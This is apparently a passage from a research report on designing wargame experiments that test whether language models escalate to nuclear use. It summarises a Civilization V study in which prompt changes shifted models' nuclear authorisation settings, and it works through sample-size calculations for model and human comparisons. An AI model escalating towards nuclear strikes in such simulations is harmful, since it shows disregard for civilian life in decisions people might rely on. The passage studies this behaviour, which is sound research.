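None of these versions tests the effect of the training text directly. If one model escalates in all four and another in none, the difference comes from the models, but either their training text or their later training could be the cause. A researcher could train one copy of an open model on accounts of compromise and de-escalation, train another on the same amount of unrelated text, and have both play. If the first copy escalates less, that would support Panda and Reddie's explanation.

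Chen and colleagues have already run a large experiment of this type in the computer game Civilization V. The model authorises nuclear weapons by setting a number from 0 to 100, and ordinary code decides whether to launch them. The researchers took 130 moments when a model had raised this number or set it high, and had 13 models replay each one under all eight combinations of three prompt changes.

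A reminder of the harm that nuclear weapons do to civilians lowered the setting by 9.5 points on average. Deleting the written reasons for earlier decisions, which often came from another model, lowered it by 7.1 points, so the memory that the harness supplies can make a player more aggressive. Telling the model that this was not a game had no reliable effect by itself, but for Gemini 3.5 Flash it largely cancelled the effect of the reminder. Testing each change separately would have missed this interaction. The researchers chose moments of high tension, so their averages don't show how often models escalate in ordinary play.

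### How many games, and with whom

Suppose the objective raises the share of games with nuclear use from 30% to 50%. The number of games needed for each objective, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.3 and *p*₂ = 0.5, this gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 91 games for each objective and 182 in all. The same games can also test the effect of the menu, because half of them use it. Each of the four versions therefore needs about 46 games. Turns within a game can't be counted as separate samples, because one nuclear strike makes the next more likely.

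The few hundred runs that League and Dawson propose are therefore enough to detect a 20-point effect in one model. They aren't enough to test whether the objective matters more with a menu than without one, because that test compares two differences. Detecting a 20-point gap between those differences takes about four times as many runs, or more than 700. Detecting a 10-point effect of the objective alone takes nearly 800. Testing eight models would multiply all of these figures by eight, and adding a second crisis would double them again.

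People should play at least versions A and B. If nuclear use rises by a similar amount among people and models when Red must settle the dispute, the situation probably causes the effect. If it rises only among models, the simulation would mislead an analyst who wanted to learn about people.

A human experiment would have to be smaller. The earlier Taiwan wargame had 48 teams. If each team played against a scripted opponent, there would be 24 games per version, enough to reliably detect only changes of nearly 40 percentage points or more. A sample this size could still catch the worst failures, such as a model that goes from never using nuclear weapons to always using them because of one sentence that barely affects people.
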